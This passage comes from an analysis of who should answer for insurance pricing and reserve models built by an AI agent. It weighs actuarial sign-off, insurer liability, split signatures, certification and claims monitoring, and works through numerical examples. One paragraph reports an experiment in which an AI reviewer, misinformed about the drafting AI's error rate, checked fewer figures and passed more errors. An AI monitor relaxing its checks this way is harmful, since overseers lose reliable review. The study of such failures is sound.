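Here κ is the average time to find an error if there is one, R is the time to repair it, and c is the cost if nobody finds it, all in minutes. Suppose the actuary needs an average of 60 minutes to find the postcode fault and 120 to repair it. The drivers would lose $750,000, which at $200 an hour is worth 225,000 minutes of her time. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.03%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance, then under the model she should spend nearly six hours on postcode alone.

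But the drivers bear that loss, and the insurer keeps their money unless someone makes it repay them. If the insurer expects to lose only ten hours of staff time to an undetected fault, the threshold rises to 12.5%, so at a 10% chance of a fault the insurer does best by not checking at all.

Small insurers may have a better excuse, but even one with $2 million in capital and $1 million in premiums could afford the actuary's review under a test like Connecticut's. The Connecticut Administrative Code presumes financial hardship, which can exempt an insurer from filing a required report, if the report would cost more than 1% of the insurer's capital and surplus or 3% of its premiums, whichever is less. This insurer's limit would be $20,000, and two days of the actuary's time at $200 an hour would cost $3,200.

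### Putting liability on the firm

An alternative to individual sign-off is to make the insurer refund any overcharge, whether or not anyone was careless. Nobody would have to divide the blame among the analyst, the actuary and the executive. The insurer would also have a much stronger reason to check. Even if it expected only one overcharge in five to be discovered, the expected refund from a fault would be $150,000, so checking would save money on average if the chance of a fault were above about 0.13%.

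That is a strong argument, and a rule like this would probably do more for the drivers than another line in the actuary's report. But each driver lost only $150 and has no way of knowing it, so the chance of discovery could be well below one in five. Firm liability would give the executive a reason to listen to the actuary, but the insurer would still need her, and it would still need someone with the authority to stop a bad model before it sets any premiums.

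### Splitting the signature

The insurer could instead ask several people to sign for the parts they understand. The Oregon rule allows something similar. The actuary's opinion includes a reliance paragraph covering any areas where she deferred to other experts, and each expert supplies a supporting statement. At the motor insurer, a data engineer could sign for the exclusions, the validator for the regenerated figures, and the pricing manager for the brief. Having to sign might make the pricing manager more careful about claims such as postcode being "obviously" a strong predictor.

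The risk is that nobody signs for the search, because it belongs to none of these parts. That would bring back Thompson's problem of many hands. Ghanem separates the people who approve or supervise a system's actions from an accountable owner, who sets the limits, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome. A split sign-off needs an accountable owner who sees the range of alternatives as well as the other signatures.

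### Certifying the process

A regulator or independent body could test the agent and the insurer's procedures once, then let the insurer use them for many models. American regulators are moving some way towards this for outside suppliers. The law firm Mitchell Williams (2026) reports that an NAIC working group has advanced a framework for companies that provide pricing and other models to insurers. The framework includes governance standards and continued monitoring.

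Certification suits routine choices because a tester can check many of them. If 299 independent checks find no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. The insurer could get that many checks from seven builds by checking all 48 routine points in each, though points from the same build are not fully independent. Ghanem argues that checking a sample of high-volume, reversible actions catches more errors than asking a person to approve each one, but he presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

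A certificate works less well for postcode, where each build involves a new judgement. It also goes out of date when the vendor changes the language model, and it may make reviewers less careful in the meantime. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the AI drafting a set of financial briefs made a tenth as many errors as it really did. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. People may react differently, but an insurer that relies on a certificate should find out whether they do.

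### Watching what happens after release

The last alternative is to worry less about how the agent built the model and watch whether its predictions come true. This is a reasonable option for motor insurance. Suppose similar drivers elsewhere make 0.08 claims each a year, and the model puts a 40% surcharge on 5,000 drivers. It predicts that they will make 560 claims a year, but they make about 440.

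After three months the insurer would expect 140 claims and see about 110. Random variation in a count of that size is about 12 either way, so a shortfall of 30 is a fairly clear warning. Late-reported claims would make the comparison less reliable, and an insurer that watched hundreds of groups would get some false alarms. Still, a quarterly check could have flagged a possible problem nine months before the insurer noticed it.

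Monitoring is much weaker for small groups. If the surcharge applied to only 200 drivers, the model would predict about 22 claims in a year and the insurer would see about 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Claims data also leave out people who saw the price and bought insurance elsewhere.

Outcomes are least useful as a check on reserves, where an error can stay hidden for a decade. An insurer that used the same agent every year could repeat the error ten times before the first result came in, and by then the actuary who signed the first opinion may have retired. Outcomes still have some use there, and the NAIC guidance covers comments on persistent adverse development, which means that past reserves have repeatedly turned out too low. But that evidence arrives after the insurer has relied on the reserves, so the actuary who signs this year's opinion has to judge the agent's choices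 without it.
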